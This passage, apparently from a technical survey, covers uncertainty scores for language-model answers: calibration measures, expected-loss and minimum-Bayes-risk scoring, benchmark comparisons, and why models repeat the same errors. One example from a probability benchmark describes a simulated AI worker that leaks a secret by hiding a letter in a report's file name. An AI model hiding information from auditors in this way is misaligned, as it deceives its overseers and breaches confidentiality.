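In practice, the error is calculated by sorting the answers into groups and comparing the groups. For score C, all three other groups have a lower score than group 3, but only two of them have better answers, a difference of 1/3. Group 4 has the same difference in the other direction, and groups 1 and 2 have none, so the error is the average of the four differences, 1/6, or about 0.17. Score A has an error of zero.

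When answers are simply right or wrong, Huang and colleagues prove that a strictly decreasing curve can always convert a rank-calibrated score into a calibrated probability of being right. This generalizes multiplying score A by four. They also prove that for any two values above 0 and up to 0.5, some score has the first as its rank-calibration error and the second as its ordinary calibration error, so knowing one error gives no information about the other.

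However, a low rank-calibration error doesn't guarantee a useful score. If the average loss rises steadily from 0.49 for the lowest scores to 0.51 for the highest, the error is zero, but rejecting uncertain answers barely reduces the average loss. PRR would show this, so it is best to use both measures.

Huang and colleagues tested several scores on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which are now old models. Their main finding is that the rule for grading answers can change which score performs best. They graded GPT-3.5's trivia answers by word overlap with the reference, then varied the overlap needed to count as correct. The negative log-probability of the answer had the lowest AUROC of the scores when the cut-off was below 0.2 and the highest when it was above 0.8.

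Rank-calibration needs no cut-off, but it still depends on how one grades quality. Lin and colleagues' degree-matrix score is an average pairwise loss based on entailment. For Llama 2 answering questions about supplied passages at temperature 1, its error was 0.067 when quality was defined by embedding similarity to the reference and 0.292 when it was defined by METEOR, a word-matching measure. The log-probability score had lower errors on both, 0.038 and 0.064. On a set of questions people had typed into Google, graded by word overlap, the degree-matrix score had the lower error, 0.035 compared with 0.211. These results don't support a general claim that either expected loss or token probabilities rank answers better.

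### Are the predicted losses right?

Wang and Holmes tested calibration on five sets of questions: trivia, questions typed into Google, science questions, conversational questions about a passage, and TruthfulQA, whose questions many people answer with a popular falsehood. They used up to 1,000 questions from each set and removed those with outdated answers. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5, all from 2024. Each model gave one random response as its answer to a question, and Wang and Holmes estimated the expected loss from ten samples per question. They based the loss on consistency ratings from gpt-4o-mini.

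Expected loss was compared with two methods that ask the model to assess its own answer. In one, the score comes from the probability the model gives to the answer being true. In the other, the model states its confidence as a number. Expected loss had the lowest calibration error on every dataset except TruthfulQA, where a model may repeat the same falsehood in every sample, making its predicted loss close to zero.

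All three methods were overconfident on questions where they predicted little error. The two self-assessment methods could also be underconfident where they predicted a lot of error. Models with better answers were generally better calibrated, but calibration still differed a good deal among models of similar accuracy.

An earlier study had found that instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, makes token probabilities much less well calibrated, raising the calibration error by 0.1 to 0.2 on three of these sets. Wang and Holmes compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 before and after this training. Measured by expected loss, its calibration deteriorated far less, except on TruthfulQA, which was also the only set where tuning clearly improved the answers. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, calibration often improved. On the two sets that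 Wang and Holmes inspected, the tuned model's answers varied about as much as before but were better on the whole.

A plausible explanation is that instruction tuning affects the wording of a model's answers more than how often they differ in meaning. Token probabilities reflect both kinds of variation, while a loss that ignores wording reflects only differences in meaning. Selective answering, which depends on ranking, also worked about as well or better after tuning.

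On translation, calibration varied widely between models. Wang and Holmes measured it for English sentences translated into Tamil and Kurdish, using a loss based on shared strings of characters. Gemini 1.5 Pro had calibration errors of 0.250 and 0.356. GPT-4o had errors of 0.065 and 0.010 according to the paper's appendix, though the main text gives an average of 0.083. Gemini is by far the worst on either set of figures. A user who had checked calibration on GPT-4o and then switched to Gemini would have been misled by its predicted losses.

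### How noise distorts measured calibration

A measured calibration error is partly noise. With 1,000 questions in ten bins of 100, the share of wrong answers in a bin has a standard error of up to 0.05. A perfectly calibrated score whose predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 would still have a measured error of about 0.03, because the formula takes absolute values, so random positive and negative gaps can't cancel. A difference of 0.02 between two methods on such a test means little without an estimate of its uncertainty, which is why Wang and Holmes report confidence intervals.

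Using few samples per question causes another error, which adding questions does not reduce. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated because, on every question, its answer is wrong with probability 0.1 and a new sample disagrees with that answer with probability 0.1. If we estimate the disagreement from ten samples, all ten agree with the answer on 35% of the questions. The predicted loss there is 0, but the actual loss is 0.1. On another 26% of the questions, at least two samples disagree, and the prediction of 0.2 or more is too high. The measured calibration error is 0.07, even with a million questions.

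Ten samples can therefore make a calibrated model look overconfident at low scores and underconfident at high ones. This probably accounts for some of the overconfidence Wang and Holmes observed at low scores. It can't explain all of it, because the self-assessment methods, which don't count disagreements among samples, were also overconfident in that range. Repeating the analysis with 50 or 100 samples on a subset of the questions would show how much of the error comes from using only ten samples.

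Ordinary test questions are also limited when the outcome is partly random, because the test set contains only one outcome for each question and nobody knows what the right probability was. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by generating questions from simulated worlds in which they can calculate the exact probability of each outcome.

In one of their worlds, an AI worker may leak a secret letter by hiding it in the file name of a report. It does so half the time, and the file name is otherwise random. Suppose an auditor knows only that the secret is one of eight letters, and one of those eight appears in the position where the worker would hide it. A given letter from the eight appears there with probability 1/8 if the worker leaked and 1/26 if it did not, so the probability of a leak is

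(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/26) = 26/34 ≈ 0.765

The best answer under right-or-wrong loss is "leaked", and the minimum risk is 0.235. A model could in principle learn this from labelled examples, but the text doesn't state the rule about the position.

Dai and colleagues tested 16 models from 2026 on this world and two others, one about acceptance of scientific papers and one about defaults on company debt. Each model read 25 labelled examples and then gave a probability for each new case. The researchers measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the exact probability and the reported one, which is the logarithmic loss the model could have avoided. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the exact probabilities for papers, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest for leaks and defaults.

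More evidence did not always help. On papers, the average divergence of GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 0.199 without labelled examples to 0.411 with 50 of them, though its results varied considerably between runs. Jev, a model built to output probabilities for decisions, improved from 0.248 to 0.203.

This benchmark tests the probabilities that models report, so it doesn't show whether the same models' sampled responses are calibrated. One could find out by sampling many answers to each case and comparing the share of each answer with its exact probability. The benchmark does confirm the point about noise. Dai and colleagues' estimate of the largest calibration error over many subgroups was above zero at every sample size they tried, even for the exact probabilities, whose true error is zero.

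### Does the score find the worst answers?

Tomov and colleagues made the broadest comparison of rankings, covering five task forms: single labels, sets, graphs extracted from news summaries, embeddings of translations, and probability distributions over answers. They drew 20 samples per prompt from each of four models at default settings: Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 30 billion.

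The competing scores included semantic entropy, kernel language entropy, the probability of the whole response, and the model's own estimate that its answer is true. Three more appear in the table below. SAR ("shifting attention to relevance") combines token probabilities with the similarity between responses and gives more weight to the tokens that matter for the meaning. CoCoA, discussed in the next part, also combines token probabilities with similarity. Task-form entropy is the entropy of the samples after they are mapped to a label, set or graph, so it benefits from the same mapping as the expected loss but doesn't use the distance between answers.

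The minimum Bayes risk was the best score on four of the five forms. On single labels it was competitive but came first for only one of the four models. The table gives PRR values averaged over the models, and the right column shows the best competing score in each row.

| Task form and measure of quality | Minimum Bayes risk | Semantic entropy | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single labels, right or wrong | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.60 (task-form entropy) |
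| Sets, Hamming distance | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.71 (task-form entropy) |
| Distributions, Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.64 (SAR) |
| Translations, cosine distance | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.20 (SAR) |
| Translations, COMET | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.28 (CoCoA) |
| Summaries, Hamming distance | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.23 (SAR) |
| Summaries, F1 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 (SAR) |
| Summaries, AlignScore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.10 (SAR) |

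AlignScore is a learned measure of whether one text supports the claims in another.

The result for single labels is what the theory predicts, since the minimum right-or-wrong risk and semantic entropy differ only in how they treat minority answers. For sets and distributions, taking the distance between answers into account helps, though the averages don't show how much the benefit varies between models. On sets, the risk score had a PRR of 0.776 for the smaller Qwen model, compared with 0.391 for semantic entropy. For the smaller Gemma model, the values were 0.819 and 0.776.

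For sets, replacing semantic entropy with task-form entropy raises the average PRR from 0.63 to 0.71, and replacing task-form entropy with the minimum risk raises it to 0.78. Roughly half the improvement therefore seems to come from mapping each response to a clean set of items, a step that doesn't use a loss. A user who can't decide on a loss could still gain a good deal from the mapping.

The score has its lowest PRR on translation, at about 0.3, which means that rejecting the most uncertain translations achieves less than a third of the possible improvement. Semantic entropy is nearly useless for translation, probably because few translations of a whole sentence entail each other exactly, so almost every sample ends up in its own group.

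Tomov and colleagues report similar results for Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters on most of the more complicated forms. However, the paper's appendix lists identical PRR values for both the constructed best answer and the answer found by beam search. The two answers often differ, so one set of values must be mislabelled. The comparison between scores still holds for whichever answer the values describe, but we can't conclude from them that the risk score works equally well for both.

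### Adding token probabilities

The methods above judge an answer by the other answers the model might have given. When token probabilities are available, a user can also consider how probable the shown answer itself was. Vashurin and colleagues combine the two in CoCoA, short for "confidence and consistency-based approaches". Let a be the shown answer, let u(a) be a measure of uncertainty based on its token probabilities, and let w(a, y) be the similarity between a and a sampled response y. They define a loss

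L(a, y) = u(a) · (1 − w(a, y))

Since u(a) doesn't depend on y, it comes out of the average, and the expected loss is

R(a) = u(a) · (1/M) · Σ_i (1 − w(a, y_i))

They try three measures for u(a). The first is 1 minus the probability of the response. The second is the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −log p over the tokens. For the answer "1932", with token probabilities of 0.99 and 0.61, this average is 0.25 and the perplexity is 1.29. The third is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, averaged over the tokens.

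This loss is odd by the standards of decision theory, because the harm a wrong date does shouldn't depend on how probable the model thought it was. Suppose every answer has only one wording and the loss is right-or-wrong. The model gives 1932 a probability of 0.6 for the first bridge, so u is 0.4, and the share of samples that disagree is also 0.4. CoCoA multiplies them and gets 0.16. This is the square of the expected loss, so it ranks answers the same way but no longer predicts how often they are wrong. CoCoA is best understood as a ranking score that happens to have the form of an expected loss.

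The extra factor can help when the comparison is imperfect or the samples are few. Two answers may look equally consistent over ten samples even though the model gave one a much lower probability. The factor could also mislead, because a correct answer in an unusual wording also has a low probability. If the samples agree with that answer, though, multiplying by the near-zero disagreement keeps the score low. Vashurin and colleagues found that multiplying the factors worked better than adding them.

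They tested CoCoA on three models without instruction tuning: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B. The models answered four sets of questions, which included school mathematics and multiple-choice tests. They also translated French and German into English and wrote one-sentence news summaries. A network trained on human ratings of sentence similarity compared the greedy answer with the samples. The table shows PRR, calculated for rejecting up to half of the answers and averaged over the three models.

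| Score | Questions | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Perplexity | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Probability of the response | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Expected dissimilarity of the shown answer | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| CoCoA with the probability of the response | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.32 |

The CoCoA variant that uses the probability of the response beat every non-CoCoA score for all three models on all three tasks. Its advantage over expected dissimilarity alone was small on question answering and large on translation and summarization.

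Perplexity, which needs no samples, beat semantic entropy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. On Llama's summaries, perplexity scored 0.369 and semantic entropy 0.033. On Mistral's questions, they effectively tied at 0.424 and 0.423. Anyone with access to token probabilities should therefore compare a sampling method with perplexity before sampling ten responses per question.

The expected dissimilarity was almost useless for summaries written by Llama and Mistral, with PRR values of 0.024 and 0.051. The likely cause is that the test and the score used different losses. The test measured whether the article supported the summary, while the score measured whether the sampled summaries resembled one another. Summaries of the same article can emphasise different true facts, which the general-purpose similarity score counts as disagreement. Vashurin and colleagues got better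 results on summaries when they used AlignScore to compare the samples, which supports this explanation.

To reduce computation, they also trained a small network to predict the expected dissimilarity from the language model's internal activations while it writes the greedy answer. Training requires sampled responses but no correct answers, and the trained network then replaces the sampling. For Llama, PRR was 0.449 on questions and 0.502 on translation with the predicted factor, compared with 0.451 and 0.519 with the sampled one.

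These tests have no error bars. Vashurin and colleagues argue that three models and seven datasets amount to 21 independent runs. This gives some support to large, consistent differences such as those on translation, but it doesn't show how much a single PRR value would change with a new batch of samples. In the tests by Tomov and colleagues, CoCoA mostly ranked below the minimum Bayes risk. CoCoA compared the texts in those tests, while the risk score compared task forms. Multiplying the task-specific risk by a token-probability factor might do better than either score, but neither group tested this.

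### How fair are these comparisons?

Several of these experiments use the same loss to compute the score and to test it, while the competing scores do not use that loss. A score based on the Hamming distance between sets has an obvious advantage when the task is to predict the Hamming distance to the correct set.

Wang and Holmes acknowledge that only their method used the judge's ratings. They argue that users often have a loss, or a reasonable substitute, and that being able to use it is a merit of the method. This is a fair defence if the aim is to predict a loss the user cares about, but it is much weaker as evidence that expected loss detects errors better in general.

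Tomov and colleagues tested the score on summaries. They computed the risk with the Hamming distance and then graded the summaries in three ways. When they also graded with the Hamming distance, the risk score had a PRR of 0.60, and the best competing score had 0.23. When they graded with F1, which corrects for the size of the summary, the risk score's PRR fell to 0.26, below SAR's. Much of the advantage under the Hamming distance may come from size. A summary with more relations has both a larger possible risk and a larger possible distance from the reference, so the score can predict the distance even if it can't separate good summaries from bad ones of the same length.

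The other two checks are more favourable. When AlignScore graded the summaries, the risk score led by 0.30 to 0.10, and on translation it kept its lead when COMET replaced the cosine distance. The tests of CoCoA also provide some independent evidence, because they measured similarity between samples and quality in different ways. In those tests, the expected dissimilarity of the shown answer beat semantic entropy in eight of nine combinations of model and task. However, the two scores compare texts with different networks, so some of the advantage may come from the better network.

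Using the same judge model to compute the expected loss and to grade the answers causes a less visible problem for calibration. Suppose a system's answers are wrong half the time, half of the samples conflict with the answer shown, and the judge misses one conflict in five in both roles. The predicted loss and the measured error rate are then both 0.4 instead of 0.5, so the expected loss appears perfectly calibrated. A competing method that correctly reports a 0.5 chance of error appears to be off by 0.1. Wang and Holmes report confirming that their judge agreed with human perception, which makes a large distortion of this kind less likely.

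Grading errors matter even when the score and the test have nothing in common. Suppose half of the answers are right, and the grader mislabels a random tenth of the right answers and a random tenth of the wrong ones. A score with a true AUROC of 0.80 then has a measured AUROC of 0.74. Random errors like these shrink the differences in AUROC between scores but don't change their ranking. Errors that depend on something that also affects the score, such as answer length, can change the ranking, as Santilli and colleagues warned.

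A fairer test would give every method the same task forms, and the same loss where a method can use one. It would grade the answers with a different measure and have people grade a few hundred of them. Tomov and colleagues come closest, with their task-form entropy and alternative measures of quality. On their evidence, expected loss has a real advantage for structured answers and translations, but hardly any for short answers that are either right or wrong.

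## Confident errors and correct answers with high scores

Tests on many questions show how a score behaves on average, but someone asking a single question wants to know what the score guarantees for that question.

### What a high score proves

When there is one right answer t, the sampled responses miss it by R(t) on average, which is at least the score R(â) if the loss is symmetric and t is among the allowed answers. Tomov and colleagues derive this bound for the response distribution, but it also holds for averages over a batch of ten or twenty responses. Sampling error therefore doesn't weaken the guarantee that the responses in the batch miss t on average by at least the score computed from them.

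The bound can fail if the system looks for the best answer only among the samples, because t may not be one of them. When three responses named three different oceans, the best of them had an expected Hamming distance of 4/3. If the ship in question sank in a lake, the right answer is the empty set, and each response misses it by only 1. If the loss is a true distance, half the score is still a lower bound on R(t), because the best sample's risk is at most the average pairwise loss, which is at most 2R(t) by the triangle inequality.

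The guarantee does not apply to low scores or to the reported answer. If all twenty responses give 1932 as the year the bridge opened, but it opened in 1937, the score is 0 and every response is off by five years. If three responses put a weight at 90, 100 and 110 kg and the true weight is 100 kg, the minimum risk under absolute error is about 6.7 kg, even though the reported median is correct.

Squared error makes the separation explicit. If m is the mean of the responses, splitting the error as in the derivation of the variance gives

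R(t) = (m − t)² + variance

The variance is the score, and (m − t)² is the actual loss of the reported answer. We can't infer the size of one from the size of the other. The three weights have a variance of 66.7 although their reported answer has no error, while twenty copies of 1932 have a variance of 0 and a reported answer with a loss of 25.

For a true distance d, the triangle inequality limits the reported answer's loss from both sides. A detour through a response y gives d(â, t) ≤ d(â, y) + d(y, t), and a detour through â gives d(t, y) ≤ d(t, â) + d(â, y). Averaging both over y gives

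R(t) − R(â) ≤ d(â, t) ≤ R(t) + R(â)

The limits on the reported answer's loss are 0 and 13.3 kg for the three weights, and both are five years for the twenty copies of 1932. Since R(â) ≤ R(t), the reported answer's loss is never more than twice the average loss of the responses. However, both limits depend on R(t), which nobody can calculate without the right answer, so the score alone is compatible with any loss from zero upwards.

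The reported answer can also improve most on the model's usual output when the score is high. On questions with several answers, Tomov and colleagues found that the set they assembled from the samples outperformed the beam-search answer most when the samples had high entropy. When entropy was low, the two answers were mostly the same. A high score is therefore a stronger reason to avoid showing a random response than to distrust the Bayes-optimal answer.

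### How far predicted and actual losses can differ

The right answer may itself be random, so let p* be its true distribution and let p be the response distribution. The predicted loss of an answer a is the average of d(a, y) over p, and its actual expected loss is the average of d(a, y*) over p*. To compare them, pair each bit of probability in p with an equal bit in p*. For each pair, the triangle inequality gives

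|d(a, y) − d(a, y*)| ≤ d(y, y*)

Averaging over all pairs shows that the predicted and actual losses differ by at most the average of d(y, y*). This is true for every way of pairing the two distributions, including the one that makes the average smallest. That smallest average is the 1-Wasserstein distance, W(p, p*), so

|predicted loss of a − actual loss of a| ≤ W(p, p*)

One can picture each distribution as piles of sand, one on each possible answer. The work of moving sand is the amount moved times the distance, and W is the least total work needed to turn one set of piles into the other. If the first bridge did open in 1932, turning the model's responses into certainty about that year means moving 30% of the sand by one year and 10% by fifty years, so W is 5.3 years. The predicted loss of 1932 is also 5.3 years and its actual loss is 0, so the gap is as large as the bound allows. When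 there is a single right answer t, all the sand has to end up at t, so W equals R(t).

Suppose a train is on time half the time and ten minutes late otherwise, but 70% of a model's responses say it will be on time. Answering "on time" has a predicted loss of 3 minutes and an actual expected loss of 5. Moving 20% of the probability by ten minutes corrects the distribution, so W is 2 minutes. An incorrect distribution can also lead to a worse choice of answer. W limits the error in each answer's predicted loss, so the answer with the lowest predicted loss has an actual expected loss at most 2W above the lowest possible.

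If W is small for every question, every predicted loss is close to the actual loss. Calibration is a weaker requirement, because overestimates on some questions can cancel underestimates on others with the same score. Even on one question, a predicted loss can be right by luck. This happens if the bridge opened in 1942, every sample gives 1932, and the reported answer, which comes from a separate run, is 1937. The predicted and actual losses are then both five years, although W is ten.

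Samples can't reveal W, because they come only from p. If all twenty sampled responses give 1932, they look the same whether the bridge opened in 1932 or 1937, and drawing more samples would not help. Estimating the gap requires other information, such as known answers, another model or a reliable source.

### How often models repeat the same error

When all responses agree, the estimated right-or-wrong risk is zero, but the actual risk is the share of unanimous answers that are wrong. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured this share on factual questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight candidate answers to each question in several medical exams, and *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) compared twelve answers to each of 93 questions about legal documents. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) had models choose from given candidates on 1,700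 questions, each presented eight times.

| Questions | Source | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Legal documents, three general-purpose models | *Same Scores, Different Decisions* | 8–14% |
| Medicine, MedQA | *Unanimously Wrong* | 13% |
| Medicine, MMLU-Pro | *Unanimously Wrong* | 18% |
| Choice among candidates, general-purpose models | *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* | 18–22% |
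| Medicine, MedMCQA | *Unanimously Wrong* | 22% |
| Trivia, Qwen3-8B | Ma and colleagues | 25% |
| Chinese factual questions, Qwen3-8B | Ma and colleagues | 44% |
| Medicine, MedXpertQA | *Unanimously Wrong* | 79% |

When all the candidate responses agree, the score is zero, but the error rate at that score depends heavily on how difficult the questions are. It was 13% on one medical exam and 79% on MedXpertQA, an expert-level exam where the responses still agreed unanimously on 29% of the questions.

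The share of errors that are unanimous across samples is the share a user can't catch by rejecting answers with high scores. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), about 12% of the false answers that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave to questions about a passage were identical in all ten samples. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that leading models gave five identical answers to 92–97% of the questions on an official law-school admission test, and that their few errors were the same in all five. Part of the contrast arises because multiple-choice questions leave less room for variation than free text. A very accurate model can also give few wrong unanimous answers even though nearly all of its errors are unanimous.

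In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern within families of models. They called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 samples all had the same wrong meaning. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about the same number of self-consistent errors or slightly more. They sampled at temperature 0.5, which probably produced more self-consistent errors than temperature 1 would have.

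Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for detecting the inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for the self-consistent ones. The low values follow almost directly from the definition, because the entropy is zero or close to it when every sample repeats the error, and no correct answer can score below zero.

### Consistency as evidence of correctness

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that most uncertainty scores for language models are a form of clustering, the grouping of data points by similarity. Semantic entropy forms groups explicitly, and the eigenvalue scores estimate the number of groups. Chen and colleagues also include the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, because they think it reflects clusters in the model's internal states. They argue that these scores measure how consistent a model is, not whether it is right, because clustering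 can show how tightly points lie together but not whether a group corresponds to anything real.

As evidence that the scores are arbitrary, they compared the questions that three methods rated most uncertain, using a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They measured the Jaccard overlap between lists, which is the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on either.

| Methods compared | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 30% |
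|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and eigenvalue score | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Semantic entropy and self-assessed probability | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Eigenvalue score and self-assessed probability | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Two random lists | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The last row, which is simple arithmetic, shows that some of the overlaps are barely above chance. Two scores with low overlap can still both be very useful for finding errors. Suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, and two scores each flag 100 questions, 80 of which are wrong. If they flag errors independently, they share only about 22 questions, for an overlap of 0.12. The figures do show that the choice of score has large practical consequences, which is a good reason to base it on the decision at hand.

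The argument about consistency is stronger, and it doesn't depend on clustering. Expected loss doesn't require grouping the answers, but it is still computed from the samples, so twenty identical answers get the same score whether they are right or wrong. Chen and colleagues consider the defence that an uncertainty score should measure the model's confidence in an answer, even if the answer is false. They reply that a score that accurately measures confidence in a false answer is useless as a safeguard. The defence correctly describes what expected loss measures, but most users want the score to work as a safeguard, as the reply assumes.

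The scores carry some information about correctness, so calling them blind to factual reality goes too far. When a question has only one right answer, disagreement between responses proves that at least one is wrong, even without labels. Agreement is also evidence of correctness, though its strength varies. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students collected from three GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers per question in each run. The rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was correct was positive in all twelve comparisons, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59.

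On graduate-level science questions, agreement among answers was least informative for GPT-4.1, the largest of these models. At least 80% of its answers agreed in 77% of the runs. The majority answer was right in 52% of those runs, compared with 48% of all runs, so keeping only the consistent answers raised accuracy by about four percentage points. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, the same rule raised accuracy from 58% to 72%. These models are from 2025, but measuring agreement separately for each model is still useful.

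Chen and colleagues expect the relation to break down where reliability matters most. They attribute high average AUROC values mainly to easy cases in which wrong answers vary. Results on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular falsehoods, support this view. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 on that benchmark.

Among other remedies, they propose setting the threshold so that fewer than 0.1% of correct answers trigger an alarm, then counting how many errors trigger it. Repeated errors would count as misses. Lowering the threshold to catch them would also reject unanimous correct answers, which have the same score. On MedQA, this would mean rejecting the 59% of questions with unanimous answers, about 87% of which are right.

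### Asking the same model differently

A model that repeats an error may still be able to produce the right answer. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested two models with 8 and 12 billion parameters on factual questions, varying the wording, instructions and sampling settings. For 62% of the questions that a model first got wrong, at least one variation produced the right answer. For 36%, the model neither gave the right answer nor expressed uncertainty under any variation. The model's wrong answers to one of these questions may still differ from each other, so the expected loss can be high for some of them.

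Telling the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain reduced this last group from 36% to 4%. In most of the other cases, the model expressed uncertainty under at least one variation. This is a large effect for one sentence in a prompt, provided that the loss treats "I don't know" as a separate answer. On average, seven uncertainty-based detectors missed half of the remaining persistent errors, although their results varied widely.

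A model may give different reasons for the same answer. *Unanimously Wrong* computed semantic entropy over the reasons given for unanimous answers. This separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.59 on MedQA. Having the model answer again and counting how often it kept its answer gave 0.64, and combining the two signals gave 0.69. That is better than chance (0.5), but far too low to rely on alone.

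Ma and colleagues use the raw scores a model assigns to tokens before it converts them to probabilities. The conversion removes the overall level of the scores, which may be lower on unfamiliar material. Among unanimous answers, their method had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67. They concede that training does not directly set this level, since adding the same number to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

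### Averaging over several models

Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, average the expected loss over several models, or several versions of one model. If y_ki is the i-th of M responses from model k, and there are K models, the expected loss of an answer a becomes

R(a) = (1/K) · Σ_k (1/M) · Σ_i L(a, y_ki)

If several models each repeat a different answer, each has zero risk, but a mixture of them has positive risk. Suppose the bridge opened in 1937, and one model always answers 1932 while another always answers 1937. W is five years for the first model, zero for the second and 2.5 years for an equal mixture of the two. In general, a mixture is never further from the truth than its members are on average.

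Daheim and colleagues get several versions of one model by learning a range of plausible values for each weight, the numbers that determine a network's behaviour, and then drawing weights from those ranges. This adds little computation to training, but the versions can be too similar to help. In translation models trained from scratch, versions from one training run did not consistently beat a single model, whereas separately trained models often did. Translation quality rose with the diversity of the models' outputs. The expected similarity of the responses also helped decide when to withhold a translation. It worked well with random samples from a single model, and better with several models.

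Comparing responses across models helps most when each model's own responses agree. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest average pairwise loss within one model, wrong answers disagreed with the other models significantly more than right ones did. Sampling two responses from each of the five models also detected errors better overall than sampling ten from one model. The models should be of similar quality, since a weak model can disagree with a strong one even when the strong one is right.

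Errors that all the models share remain undetected, and estimates of how common they are vary widely. Tan and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 consistently repeated only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), however, models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

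At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of those questions, so the models were almost never unanimous when the majority was wrong. Comparing several models can therefore be more useful for flagging doubtful answers than for choosing the right answer by vote. But a single dissenting model is weak evidence of an error, since some model will often be wrong when the majority is right.

On 6 of the 198 problems in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models agreed on an answer that graders marked wrong. Two of those answers were right but in an unexpected format, so the models shared an actual error on about 2% of the problems. Shared errors may become more common as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they were more accurate or came from the same developer.

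### Labelled answers and outside sources

Questions with known answers provide a direct check on correctness that samples lack. The simplest way to use them is to replace a score of zero with the observed error rate of unanimous answers. This corrects the predicted loss on average but doesn't identify which unanimous answers are wrong. The labelled questions also have to resemble the new ones; a correction estimated on MedQA, for example, would be badly wrong on MedXpertQA.

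Researchers can also use labels to train a probe, a small network that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. *The Confidence Manifold* reports AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92 for probes on TruthfulQA. Tan and colleagues' probes scored 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors, but only 0.69 to 0.79 when the training questions came from a different dataset. Adding a probe on a second model that read the same answer raised these ranges to 0.81 to 0.93 and 0.79 to 0.88. Probes therefore find many repeated errors that sampling misses, but they require access to activations and still miss some errors, especially on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

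Outside sources can expose an error that every model shares. Chen and colleagues recommend splitting long answers into individual claims and checking each against search results, databases or, for logical claims, a proof checker. Such checks fail when the source is wrong, irrelevant or doesn't cover the claim. In tests by Kim and colleagues, methods that used external knowledge corrected only about 20% of the persistent errors they detected, although other methods corrected hardly any. Kim and colleagues suggest that correction depends on whether the added material contains the missing fact.

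Someone could settle the date of the bridge by checking the city archive, but a score of zero gives them no reason to look. Anyone who uses the score to choose which answers to check should therefore also check a random sample of low-scoring answers.

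## Questions with several valid answers or an unclear meaning

Suppose a user asks a model to name an animal that lives in the desert, and the model answers camel, scorpion, fennec fox and rattlesnake equally often. All four answers are right, but under right-or-wrong loss each disagrees with three quarters of the samples, so the minimum Bayes risk is 0.75 and the semantic entropy is log 4, or 1.39. A model that gave four different opening years for a bridge equally often would get the same scores, although at least three quarters of its answers would be wrong.

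The problem comes from the loss, because setting L(camel, scorpion) to 1 assumes that "camel" is wrong whenever "scorpion" is right. This is true when a question asks for an opening year, but not when it asks for a desert animal. A high score guarantees a high average error only under the same assumption. The samples' average loss against any one valid answer is still at least the score, but the user only cares about the loss against the nearest valid answer, which is zero for every sample here.

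The desert question comes from *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes it from questions whose meaning is unclear. "In what year did the bridge open?" is unclear unless the user has said which bridge. A model that always assumes the Sydney Harbour Bridge will answer 1932 every time and get a score of zero. This is too low, since the user may have meant the Golden Gate Bridge, which opened in 1937. The desert question instead gets a score that is too high.

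### What one right answer guarantees

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2026) explains why scores based on samples work on ordinary test questions but can fail on questions with several answers. For example, "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?" has one answer, insulin, while "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" has several, including metformin and sulfonylureas. If p* is the true distribution over answers and p is the response distribution, the expected logarithmic loss of reporting p is the entropy H(p*) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p*‖p). The paper defines the entropy as the aleatoric uncertainty and the divergence as the epistemic uncertainty (EU). When there is one right answer t, the entropy is zero and the divergence is −log p(t).

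In that case, high entropy forces high epistemic uncertainty. If H(p) ≥ δ, no answer can have a probability above some limit α, and this includes the right answer, so EU ≥ −log α. For K possible answers, α solves

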